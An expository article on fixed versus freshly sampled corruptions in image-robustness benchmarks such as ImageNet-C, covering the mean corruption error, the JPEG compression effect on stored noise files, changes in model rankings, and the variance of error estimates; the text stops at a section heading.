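# Fixed and freshly sampled corruptions in robustness testing and training

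## Corruptions, and the two ways to produce them

Corruption robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when noise, blur, fog, typing errors or similar damage degrades its input. Researchers measure it by damaging clean inputs and counting the model's mistakes, and they try to improve it by training on damaged inputs. In both cases, they can damage each input once in advance and save the result to disk, or damage the clean input again each time the model receives it.

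*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known benchmark of corrupted photographs. One of its corruptions is Gaussian noise, the grainy speckle that cameras produce in low light. The software library YAMLE contains a version of the benchmark's code. Its noise function rescales the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, adds to each an independent random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and clips any result that falls outside the range. The function takes no random seed, so two calls on the same photograph normally produce two different images, equally grainy but with the specks in different places.

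A researcher can run the corruption function once on a photograph and save the result, or run it again every time the photograph is loaded. The resulting images look nearly the same to a person. But a network that trains for 90 epochs (full passes through the training data) would train on the same noisy image 90 times if the result is saved, and on 90 different noisy images if the function runs at each load.

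### Family, severity and draw

A *corruption* is a change to an input that leaves the correct answer the same. For example, a photo of a dog with added noise still shows a dog. We write a corruption as $c(x; f, s, \omega)$, where $x$ is the clean input and $f$ is the *corruption family*, the kind of change, such as Gaussian noise or fog, with its adjustable settings. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists 15 families in ImageNet-C and 19 in CIFAR-C, its counterpart for very small images. The families fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital damage such as JPEG compression.

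The *severity* $s$ is the strength setting, from 1 to 5 in both benchmarks. The *draw* $\omega$ is one random outcome, everything that the family and severity leave to chance. For Gaussian noise it is a whole array of random numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel:

$$c(x; \text{Gaussian}, s, \omega) = \mathrm{clip}(x + \sigma_s\,\omega)$$

In the YAMLE code, the standard deviation $\sigma_s$ is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38 at severities 1 to 5 for images more than 64 pixels wide. For images of 32 pixels or fewer, the highest severity uses only 0.10, which is weaker than severity 2 on the larger images, so the same severity number can mean different strengths in different benchmarks. A higher severity number also doesn't always mean a more harmful corruption when the corruptions come from different families. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that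 answer questions about images. Averaged over nine of them, glass blur at its lowest severity lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, while a brightness reduction at its highest severity lowered it by 1.6.

Severity and draw are easy to run together, since both change how the picture looks. An audit in *OccStress* (2025), a benchmark for systems that forecast which cells of a three-dimensional grid will be occupied, separates them nicely. It regenerated the same corruptions five times over 5,119 frames at one severity. For the "dropout" corruption the average number of altered cells varied by only 0.19% between versions. Yet any two versions shared, on average, just 45% of the cells that either of them had altered. The amount of damage stayed put and its location moved. (The audit covered the generator only, so it leaves open what the movement does to a model's score.)

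Some families of corruption involve no randomness. Flipping a photograph upside down gives the same result every time, so saving the flipped images and regenerating them differ only in the disk space and computing time they use. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation wherever they could. For instance, each fog cloud is unique to its image.

Masked pretraining stretches the definition a little. A network sees an input with some parts hidden by a randomly drawn mask and learns to predict those parts. The original content stays the same, but a new mask hides different parts of it, which changes both the input and what the network must predict. In *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026) therefore treat the number of masks per sample as the number of distinct prediction tasks that the sample supplies.

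### What a test estimates and what training minimises

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over inputs and corruptions, with the corruptions weighted by roughly how often they occur in the world. Turned into an error rate for a model $h$, with the draw written out, this is

$$\mathrm{Err}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{f,s,\omega}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(c(x; f, s, \omega)) \neq y\}\big]$$

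where $y$ is the correct answer and the bracket equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. It is an average. An adversary who could pick the worst $\omega$ for each photograph would get a higher number, and that is a separate field of study.

In practice benchmarks fix a list of families and severities and report each error rate, or a summary. The usual summary is the *mean corruption error* (mCE): a model's error on each corruption divided by a reference model's error, averaged over corruptions. With $E_{s,f}$ for the error at severity $s$ of family $f$, and $F$ families in all,

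$$\mathrm{mCE}(h) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_f \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,f}(h)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,f}(\text{reference})}$$

Dividing by a reference model's error accounts for differences in difficulty between corruption families. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. ImageNet-C uses AlexNet, an early image network, as the reference, so AlexNet scores 100% by construction.

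Nobody can compute the expectation over $\omega$ exactly, so a stored benchmark estimates it from one draw per image for each family and severity. The estimate is unbiased as long as nobody chose the draws or the model by looking at the result. Although each image gets only one draw, averaging over thousands of images also averages over thousands of draws.

What a test mostly has to do, though, is compare models, and for that a fixed draw is a real advantage. If $A$ and $B$ are the measured errors of two models, then

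$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

When both models are tested on the same noisy image of a dog, noise that hides the dog's face will tend to hurt both. The covariance between their scores is then positive, so some of the random variation cancels when the scores are compared. This cancellation is lost if each model gets its own noise draws. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to robots. It runs every task twice, with the same starting state, random seed and actions, until one thing in the scene changes in one of the runs. Two independently sampled runs might already have differed before the change, which would make its effect hard to isolate.

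Training has a different aim. *Augmentation* is training on altered versions of the training inputs with their labels unchanged, and its ideal objective averages over the same two things as the test, inputs and draws:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{f,s,\omega}\big[L(h_\theta(c(x; f, s, \omega)), y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and $L$ is the loss, a smooth measure of how wrong an answer is. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) describe the standard procedure in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*. At each step the program picks a small batch of examples, draws a fresh random transformation for each one, computes the gradient of $L$ on the transformed examples, and moves $\theta$ a small step downhill. In expectation, this gradient equals the gradient of the loss averaged over all transformations, so the procedure is ordinary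 stochastic gradient descent on that averaged loss, even though no step computes the average. Chen and colleagues show this for groups of transformations such as rotations. The argument needs only that each draw be independent of the current parameters, so it should hold for noise too.

With $K$ stored copies of each of $n$ training inputs, the program descends a different loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} L(h_\theta(c(x_i; f, s, \omega_{ir})), y_i)$$

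Medina Moreira and colleagues use a loss of this form for masks. As $K$ grows, the inner average approaches the expectation over draws. When $K$ is small, the average may differ noticeably from the expectation, and the network can lower its loss by exploiting the particular draws it is repeatedly trained on.

That is a case of *overfitting*, in which a model learns chance details of its training data that do not recur in new data. A stored noise pattern is one such detail. It appears on the same photograph at every pass, so a large enough network can learn to recognise that photograph by its noise instead of learning to recognise the dog. Mentzelopoulos and Ellenbogen (2026) had this problem in *LOBSTgER-enhance*, while training a network on about 2,500 photographs to undo artificial underwater haze, bubbles and colour shifts. Corrupting the images afresh inside the training loop was far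 too slow. Fixed pairs of clean and corrupted images were fast, but the network soon memorised patterns, so they stored the corrupted copies and replaced some of them every few epochs. This is one project's experience, not a controlled test, but it illustrates the trade-off between training speed and overfitting.

Researchers can overfit too, by picking whichever method does best on the same stored test files year after year. One precaution is to test on a *held-out corruption*, a corruption family not used in training or tuning. Wang and colleagues' definition of corruption robustness assumes that the training data contains none of the test corruptions.

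Augmentation is meant to produce *invariance*, which means that the network gives the same output whatever the draw, or $h(c(x; f, s, \omega)) = h(x)$ for every $\omega$. Training a network on the dog under many noise patterns, always with the label "dog", pushes it toward invariance. Chen and colleagues also apply the word to data. Data are invariant under rotation if a rotated photograph is as likely to occur as the original. They point out that data cannot be exactly invariant under added noise, because the noise changes the distribution of the images. A network may still label both the clean and noisy images "dog", but their guarantees for exactly invariant data do not cover added noise.

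### Four protocols

Under a *static protocol*, a program generates the corrupted inputs once, stores them and reuses them. Under a *dynamic protocol*, it samples a new corruption each time it uses an input. Intermediate arrangements are also possible. The table lists four arrangements for $n$ inputs, one corruption family at one severity, and $E$ uses of each input.

| Protocol | Kept on disk | Repeatable | Distinct corrupted inputs the model sees |
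|---|---|---|---|
| One stored draw ($K = 1$) | $n$ corrupted inputs | Every input, by anyone with the files | $n$ |
| $K$ fixed copies | $nK$ corrupted inputs, or the clean inputs and $K$ masks for each | Every input, by anyone with the files | $nK$, if $E$ is at least $K$ |
| Seeded generation | Clean inputs, code and seeds | Every draw, if code and software settings match | $n$ if the seed depends on the input alone; up to $nE$ if it also changes with each use |
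| Unrecorded fresh draws | Clean inputs and code | Averages only, and only roughly | Up to $nE$ |

With *K fixed copies*, the program stores $K$ draws for each input and reuses them. $K = 1$ is fully static, and very large $K$ approaches the dynamic protocol. BERT, an early language model that learned by filling in masked words, used ten copies. According to *RoBERTa* (2019), which re-examined BERT's training, the original program duplicated the text ten times, masked each copy differently and trained for 40 epochs, so the network trained on each mask four times. With a single stored mask, it would have trained on the same one 40 times, while dynamic masking would have drawn a mask afresh each time.

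*Seeded generation* computes corruptions when needed from a recorded random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, so that they can be reproduced. Saxena and colleagues define each graded corruption as a random transformation and fix a seed for every sample, so a given image at a given severity always comes out the same. The recorded seed has to control every source of randomness. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes image masks whose seeds came from Python's built-in hash function. Without one extra setting at launch, those masks would have differed between runs, even with every other random-number generator correctly seeded.

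*In-memory evaluation* means applying the corruption code to clean inputs at test time instead of reading stored corrupted files. It may or may not use recorded seeds. The ImageNet-C readme, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommends the stored files because they keep evaluation "deterministic and consistent".

Sometimes the type of corruption determines whether it can be freshly sampled during training. *The Many Faces* (Hendrycks, 2021) augments images by passing them through other neural networks. Two of those networks took one image at a time, which ruled out running them during training, so they produced a static dataset beforehand. A third, Noise2Net, could process images during training, with new random weights for every batch.

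### Other names and other meanings

Terms for the two methods vary. *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023), a survey of methods for text, calls augmentation "offline" when it happens apart from training and "online" when it is part of training. *PRIME* (2021) uses the same terms for images, with one to ten stored versions in its offline experiments. The term "static" can also mislead. Medina Moreira and colleagues point out that the static baseline in *RoBERTa* had ten masks per sequence, so its comparison with dynamic masking did not test $K = 1$.

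*On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies* (2022) uses $K$ for the number of noisy copies that accompany the clean data at each training step. $K$ does not determine whether those copies are redrawn at every step or kept fixed.

Other papers use "static" and "dynamic" differently. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) calls robustness static when the test uses single corrupted images, and dynamic when it uses sequences of more than 30 noisy frames. In robotics, the words usually describe whether the scene changes during an episode (one attempt at a task). *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026), a benchmark for robot arms, has 22 static shifts, which it sets before the robot starts and then holds fixed, and 20 "runtime" shifts, also labelled dynamic, which occur while the robot is working. The altered runs in *LIBERO-MAX*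 are also called "Dynamic", although Zhang and colleagues fix the starting state, the seed and the event in advance, which is much closer to a static way of producing test conditions.

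## How a fixed corruption benchmark is made, and when its files disagree with its code

ImageNet-C applies the static protocol on a large scale. Hendrycks and Dietterich started with the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been a standard test for image classifiers. They applied 15 corruption families to every photograph, at five severities each, and put the results online so that everyone could test on the same images. They hoped this would keep researchers from changing the test to suit themselves, or from reporting only the corruptions on which their own method did well.

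### Building the files

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made one extra family for each of the benchmark's four groups, meant for further experiments and validation. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, which includes its own version of ImageNet-C, names the four extras.

| Group | Benchmark families | Extra family |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
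| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | Saturate |

Most of these corruptions imitate effects found in real photographs. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur appears when a camera moves quickly towards an object. The elastic corruptions, which stretch or contract small regions of the picture, are more artificial.

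To make one file, a program reduces a photograph to 224 by 224 pixels (a common input size for image networks), applies one corruption family at one severity, and saves the result. If the corruption has a random part, the program samples it again for each photograph. Fifteen families at five severities give 75 conditions, so 50,000 photographs produce 3.75 million files. The four extra families would bring the total to 4.75 million.

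With one byte for each of a pixel's three colour values, an uncompressed 224 × 224 image takes 150,528 bytes, so 3.75 million of them would take about 564 GB. This is presumably why Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs. They note that an image with Gaussian noise therefore also has slight JPEG damage. Their earlier draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), does not mention compression in its description of the dataset.

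Smaller editions need much less storage. The official record of *Tiny ImageNet-C and Tiny ImageNet-P* (2019), which holds 64 by 64 pixel images and a set of perturbation sequences, comes to 7.4 GB. CIFAR-10-C stores its images in numerical arrays instead of JPEG files. According to its record, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each array starts with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 and ends with the same 10,000 at severity 5. An array with all five severities of one family takes only about 154 MB, because a CIFAR image has just 3,072 colour values. The difference in file format affects scores a great deal.

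Networks are supposed to meet these corruptions for the first time in the test. The 2018 draft told researchers not to train on any of the 75 conditions. The published paper is a little softer. It discourages such training, asks anyone who does it to say so clearly, and allows other distortions, including uniform noise, which is a fairly close relative of Gaussian noise. (How well this rule has protected the benchmark is a question about overfitting.)

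### The mean corruption error, worked through

The mCE averages one *corruption error* per family. A family's corruption error is the model's summed error over the five severities, divided by the reference model's summed error. The invented example below has two families.

| Family | Model's error at severities 1 to 5 (%) | Reference's error (%) | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 250 / 350 = 71.4% |
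| Brightness | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 150 / 250 = 60.0% |

The mCE is the average of 71.4% and 60.0%, or 65.7%. The model makes about a third fewer mistakes than the reference.

But the model may simply be a better classifier overall. Suppose its error on clean photographs is 15% and the reference's is 35%. Fog at severity 1 adds 15 points to each error, and every other condition in the table also raises both errors equally. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second measure, the *relative mCE*, which subtracts each model's clean error from its entries before dividing. In this example it is 100%, meaning that the model loses as much accuracy to corruption as the reference does.

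The two measures can also rank real networks differently. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has corruption errors from 57% on brightness to 89% on frosted glass blur. Its mCE is 76.7%, much better than that of AlexNet, the reference. But ResNets do slightly worse than AlexNet on the relative measure, because most of the improvement came from better accuracy on clean photographs.

Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any reference will do, even one that gets everything wrong. However, the choice of reference changes the scale and how much each family counts. A family on which the reference makes few mistakes gets a small denominator, so it counts more. An mCE relative to AlexNet is therefore a different quantity from an mCE relative to another network, although papers may call both mCE.

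### Stored files and regenerated ones

Anyone who has the ImageNet photographs can also run the corruption code instead of downloading the stored files, but the benchmark's readme, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, recommends the stored files for consistency. Using them avoids differences between laboratories caused by the random draw or by changes in the code or the libraries it calls. Two laboratories can confirm that they have the same data by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.classification.imagenet.imagenet_c* lists a checksum for each of five archives, one for each group and one for the extra families.

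TensorFlow's version builds the corrupted images on the user's machine, using the original ImageNet archives, which the user supplies, and another 1.98 MiB that the software downloads. The random numbers are fixed, so generating the dataset again should give the same images as long as the code hasn't changed. The version history lists several changes. Version 3.1.0 added missing corruptions and corrected both the order of cropping and resizing and the encoding of the files. A later version, 5.0.0, has no release notes.

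The order of cropping and resizing affects how much of a photograph remains. If a program shrinks a 500 by 375 pixel photograph until its short side is 256 pixels and then cuts out the central 224 by 224, the result spans 87.5% of the photograph's height. If the program cuts out the central 224 by 224 pixels first, the result spans only about 60%, so objects look larger and may lose their edges. TensorFlow's notes do not give the old and new orders, so this is only an illustration, but a network could plausibly score differently on the two sets of images even if the noise on them came from identical random numbers.

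### One network, two scores

In early 2019, a group at Google found that the stored files and the code could give very different results. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), is mainly about how mistakes on noisy images relate to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to fool a network. They trained an Inception v3, another standard image network, on ImageNet with Gaussian noise added under the dynamic protocol, choosing the noise's standard deviation at random between 0 and 0.4. That range covered the test noise, since the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.38.

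When they applied that noise in memory, the network classified 57% of the images correctly, compared with 10% on the stored files for the same family and severity. In the example they print, a person can hardly tell the two versions apart, but the network labels the in-memory version a space shuttle with 99% confidence and the stored version a submarine with 52% confidence.

The next table gives accuracies averaged over the five severities for this network and for an Inception v3 trained on clean images. The averages for fog and contrast come from Ford and colleagues' figures for each severity.

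| Family | Clean training, in memory | Clean training, stored | Noise training, in memory | Noise training, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 36.6 | 67.5 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 34.3 | 67.5 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 34.7 | 66.4 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 31.1 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
| Frosted glass blur | 26.4 | 19.3 | 39.4 | 29.8 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.0 | 33.1 |
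| Fog | 59.9 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 35.9 | 39.0 | 35.8 |

Training with noise raises accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, a gain of 27 points, when the test corruptions are applied in memory. On the stored files, the gain is less than 4 points. A researcher could therefore conclude that training with noise nearly solves the problem or that it helps only slightly, depending on which version they tested on.

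Ford and colleagues attribute the drop entirely to JPEG compression. The stored test also used old draws while the in-memory test used new ones, but that difference cannot explain a gap of 47 points at the highest severity. Even a completely new set of 50,000 photographs would normally change accuracy by only a few tenths of a point.

The paper also gives an overall average for each network, labeled "All", but the in-memory and stored averages cover different corruption families, so they are not directly comparable. The clean network scores 45.0% in memory and 38.8% on the stored files, and the noise-trained network scores 52.6% and 42.7%. Ford and colleagues left Gaussian noise out of both averages because one of the networks had trained on it. The in-memory average covers 11 families. The stored average also includes motion blur, snow and frost, which they could not run in memory because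 they could not install some of the required software.

A fairer comparison uses only corruption families scored both in memory and on the stored files. Across the seven in the table other than Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network leads by 9.0 points when the corruptions are applied in memory (49.0% against 40.0%) and by 3.2 points on the stored files (37.2% against 34.0%). In the published averages, the lead shrinks from 7.6 points to 3.9, which understates the change for these seven families.

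### What JPEG compression does to noise

A JPEG encoder first separates a picture's brightness from its colour. At common settings it then halves the resolution of the colour in both directions, because people are not very sensitive to fine colour detail. Next it cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. Finally, it divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. The steps are generally larger for the finer patterns, which are weak in photographs, so many of them round to zero in a typical block. These zeros save most of the space.

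This scheme handles Gaussian noise poorly because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and therefore spread evenly over all 64 patterns, including the fine ones that the encoder records most crudely. Weak noise may vanish from the finest patterns, while stronger noise survives in a coarser form. The colour of the noise changes more. The encoder averages the colour of four neighbouring pixels, which halves the standard deviation of their independent errors. The decoder then spreads that average back over all four, so their colour errors become similar.

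The stored images therefore contain a different kind of noise from the one in the formula. The network probably lost 47 points because it had learned to handle one exact kind of noise, independent from pixel to pixel, and this carried over poorly to a slightly different kind. The drop is still surprising, because compression, if anything, removes some of the noise. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, that networks trained with Gaussian noise filter out fine detail, so a change in the finest part of the noise might be expected to have little effect on them. Ford and colleagues take the drop as a sign of how brittle neural networks are.

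Image size might also have contributed. Inception v3 normally takes images of 299 pixels a side, and Hendrycks and Dietterich released an edition for it alongside the usual 224-pixel one. If Ford and colleagues used the 224-pixel files, enlarging them would have made the specks of noise bigger. This is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because Lopes and colleagues found a similar pattern with ResNet-50, which normally takes 224-pixel images. Their noise-trained ResNet-50 made about 38% fewer errors than an ordinary one on shot and impulse noise without the extra compression, but only 5 or 6% fewer on the stored files.

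Compression also hurts networks that never trained on noise. The clean Inception v3 loses 9 points each on defocus blur and contrast. At contrast severity 4, accuracy falls from 30.7% on images corrupted in memory to 16.2% on the stored files. The rounding step would explain the contrast loss, because lowering a picture's contrast weakens all of its wave patterns, and more of them round to zero if the encoder's step sizes stay the same.

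The stored files are arguably the more realistic test, because cameras usually compress a picture after the sensor has added its noise, so many real photographs contain noise with JPEG damage on top. The main problem is the label. The file is labelled "Gaussian noise", and a researcher who reads the score as a measure of robustness to Gaussian noise alone will be wrong by a wide margin. Ford and colleagues ask later researchers to distinguish the two versions, and they note that Hendrycks and Dietterich's own results came from the compressed files.

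### Whether the ranking of models changes

Ford and colleagues' detailed results for fog and contrast show that using the stored files instead of corrupting images in memory can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. In memory, the clean network beats the noise-trained one at all five severities of both corruptions. On the stored files, the noise-trained network wins at severities 1, 2 and 3 of both, and the clean one wins at 4 and 5, so six of the ten comparisons reverse. Some of the new margins are tiny. For fog at severity 3, the noise-trained network leads by 0.1 points (52 photographs out of 50,000), but in memory the clean network led by almost 6 points.

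A summary score computed from the same numbers also depends on whether the corruptions are applied in memory or read from the stored files. We can compute a two-family mCE for the noise-trained network, with the clean network as the reference. In memory, the noise-trained network's errors on contrast corruption add up to 305.1 over the five severities, against 274.1 for the reference, a ratio of 1.113. For fog the ratio is 1.147. The average is 113%, so noise training made the network clearly worse on these two families. On the stored files the ratios are 1.003 and 1.002, and the average is 100.2%, so the network looks almost no worse than the reference.

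CIFAR-10-C helps to show which result to believe, because its arrays involve no extra compression. Ford and colleagues found that noise training seriously hurts performance on these families there too. A network trained with mild noise scored 71.5% on fog and 58.9% on contrast, while the clean network scored 90.4% and 92.2%. The comparison with ImageNet-C is loose because the networks and images differ, but it suggests that the harm is real and that JPEG compression hides it in ImageNet-C by lowering the clean network's score to that of the noise-trained one.

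Lopes and colleagues responded to the mismatch by reporting two figures for each ImageNet model in their paper on Patch Gaussian, an augmentation that adds noise to a randomly placed square of the image instead of the whole. "Original mCE" uses the stored files, all 15 families, and AlexNet as the reference. Plain "mCE" uses images without the extra compression, 12 families (omitting frosted glass blur, motion blur and snow), and an ordinary ResNet-50 as the reference. Because of these three differences, the two numbers for one model are not directly comparable. It is fairer to compare the order of the models within each column.

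| Network and training method | Original mCE (stored) | mCE (no extra compression) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200, Patch Gaussian | 60.4% | 73.6% |
| ResNet-200, Gaussian noise | 65.8% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-200, Cutout | 67.1% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-200, ordinary training | 67.5% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 71.4% | 87.2% |
| ResNet-50, DropBlock | 73.4% | 97.1% |
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 73.9% | 89.8% |
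| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 75.3% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, Cutout | 75.8% | 100.7% |

(Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image. DropBlock switches off connected regions inside the network during training.)

Patch Gaussian comes first for each size of network whichever column one uses, so the paper's main claim holds, but other rankings change. On the stored files, the ResNet-50 with Patch Gaussian trails the much deeper ResNet-200 with ordinary training by almost 4 points, while without the extra compression it is slightly ahead. DropBlock and Gaussian noise also swap ranks. DropBlock leads by half a point on the stored files but trails by more than 7 points without the compression.

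The first of these swaps must come from the images themselves, not from the missing families or the new reference. If one uses the stored files' results for individual families to recompute mCE with only the same 12 families and the same ResNet-50 reference, the ResNet-50 with Patch Gaussian has an mCE of about 94% and the ordinary ResNet-200 about 89%, so the deeper network still does better. The swap also comes entirely from the noise families. When Lopes and colleagues leave noise out, the ordinary ResNet-200 has the lower mCE in both columns, at 88.3% against 96.9% in the uncompressed one.

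This fits the earlier pattern, in which compression shrinks the advantage of methods that train on noise and leaves most other comparisons roughly unchanged. Compression can therefore change a ranking that mixes noise-based methods with others quite a bit, but it might hardly change a ranking of networks that never trained on noise. However, two papers with a few dozen results between them are weak evidence for a general rule.

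*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) provides a much larger set of results, covering 204 ImageNet models. Because of Ford and colleagues' finding, Taori and colleagues treated stored and in-memory corruptions as separate tests. They count 38 corruption types from 20 families. Eighteen families appear in both forms, greyscale appears only in memory, and frosted glass blur appears only on disk. The in-memory versions use the group's own fast code for graphics processors, so a difference between the two forms may reflect the code as well as the compression. Anyone could use their released data to work out how much the ranking of the 204 models changes between the two forms. Taori and colleagues instead examined whether robustness to artificial corruptions predicts robustness to natural differences in photographs, and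 found at most a weak link.

Differences between training runs also complicate such comparisons. The benchmark's leaderboard, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces it, gives the ordinary ResNet-50 an mCE of 76.7%. Lopes and colleagues report 75.3% for nominally the same network on the same benchmark, and the readme cites another version of their work that reports 80.6%. A method's improvement over its own baseline is therefore more informative than its place on the leaderboard, as the readme notes about Lopes and colleagues' entry.

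### When the code changes

The same few corruption functions are repeatedly hard to run. Ford and colleagues could not run motion blur, snow or frost, and Lopes and colleagues' uncompressed benchmark lacked motion blur, snow and frosted glass blur. The imagecorruptions package, a later version of the code for general use, has rewritten versions of motion blur and snow so that users do not have to install a Linux-specific library. *Corruption Benchmarking*, a guide for the object-detection toolkit MMDetection, describes this change and others that let the code handle greyscale images and images of any size. A "snow, severity 3" image from this package therefore comes from a different program than one from the ImageNet-C archives, but the guide does not compare scores for the old and new functions, so the effect on results is unclear.

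Lopes and colleagues took their uncompressed images from the TensorFlow version in 2019. They probably used the initial release, because they had 12 corruption families and the notes for version 3.1.0 mention adding missing corruptions. If so, anyone who repeats their test with a later version will get images with a different crop and file encoding under the same dataset name. Their result might then differ from the published 87.2% for reasons unrelated to the network.

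These changes were deliberate and documented, but the corrupted images can also change when nobody has edited the corruption code. The functions rely on general image libraries to resize, blur and compress, and a new release of such a library may round differently or use another filter by default. Most of these differences are probably far too small to matter, but Ford and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume so, because a change that people could barely see lowered their network's score by 47 points. Stored files remove most of this risk, though a library still has to decode them. For regenerated images, the practical safeguard is to record the version of every library along with the seed.

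Some recent evaluations use stored corrupted images, while others generate their own. TorchUncertainty still uses the stored archives, and VLM-RobustBench generates its corruptions from fixed seeds. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares ways to adapt pretrained image networks to new tasks, and generates its corruptions with the imagecorruptions package. Its six datasets include ones of flowers, cars and aircraft, for which ImageNet-C has no files, so generating new images was the natural choice.

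That study also tests far less per condition than ImageNet-C does. It uses only severity 3 and about 1,000 test images for most datasets (420 for one), and it rotates through the corruption families from one image to the next, so each image gets a single corruption. The paper's main text describes 11 families and its appendix lists 12, but with either number, each family gets fewer than 100 images per dataset. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and more than 5 for 90, compared with 0.2 for the 50,000 photographs in one ImageNet-C condition. The design suits the study's purpose, which was to compare the pooled accuracy of 240 combinations of network, training objective and training schedule while keeping the evaluation manageable, but it could not reliably show that a network handles snow better than blur.

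## How much a robustness score depends on the random draw

The standard errors at the end of the last section combine two sources of random variation. The test set may happen to contain easy photographs, and the noise may happen to fall where it does little harm. A stored benchmark fixes both permanently, so it helps to know how much each one affects the score.

### The variance of a measured error rate

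Suppose a test has $n$ images and applies $R$ random draws of the same corruption to each. Let $p_i$ be the chance, over draws, that the model misclassifies image $i$. An image of a dog that fills the frame may have $p_i = 0$ under mild noise. An image of a distant dog may have $p_i = 0.5$, so the model's answer depends on where the specks of noise fall.

For one image, a single draw produces a mistake with probability $p_i$, and the variance of that outcome is $p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaging over $R$ independent draws divides this variance by $R$. The images also differ in difficulty, which adds $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$. Averaging over $n$ independently chosen images then divides the whole sum by $n$:

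$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{measured error}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nR}$$

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives the same formula for language models, where the randomness comes from sampling the model's answers instead of from a corruption.

Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 images with randomly drawn corruptions. It always classifies 50% of the images correctly, always misclassifies 30%, and misclassifies each of the remaining 20% on half of the draws. Its expected error is $0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 40\%$. The probability of error varies between images with a variance of $0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.25 - 0.4^2 = 0.19$. The variance due to the draw, averaged over all images, is $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$.

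| Draws per image | Standard error due to the draw (points) | Total standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.44 |

Even unlimited corruption draws per image would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the choice of images. If more images are available, testing them is a much better use of the same computing time. Testing 20,000 images once each gives a standard error of 0.35 points, while testing 10,000 images twice each gives 0.46.

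Repetition helps more when more images are borderline. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so nearly every question is borderline to some degree, and unlimited resampling removes two thirds of the variance. Here, fewer images are borderline, and unlimited resampling removes only about a fifth.

With one draw per image, the two parts of the variance add up to $0.19 + 0.05 = 0.24$, which is $0.4 \times 0.6$. For a single draw, the total always equals the error rate times the accuracy. The ordinary error bar on a stored benchmark therefore already includes the variation from the random draw, but you can't tell from it how much of the total that variation accounts for.

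Repeated draws can make a score look more precise than it is, though. A researcher who tests 10,000 images five times might treat the results as 50,000 independent ones and report a standard error of 0.22 points. The correct figure is 0.45, because the five versions of a photograph share its difficulty. Miller warns against this kind of pooling. When questions come in related groups, the remedy is a *clustered* standard error, which allows for correlation within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was about three times the naive one. The versions of a photograph under 75 corruption conditions also form such a group.

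### Giving two models the same draws

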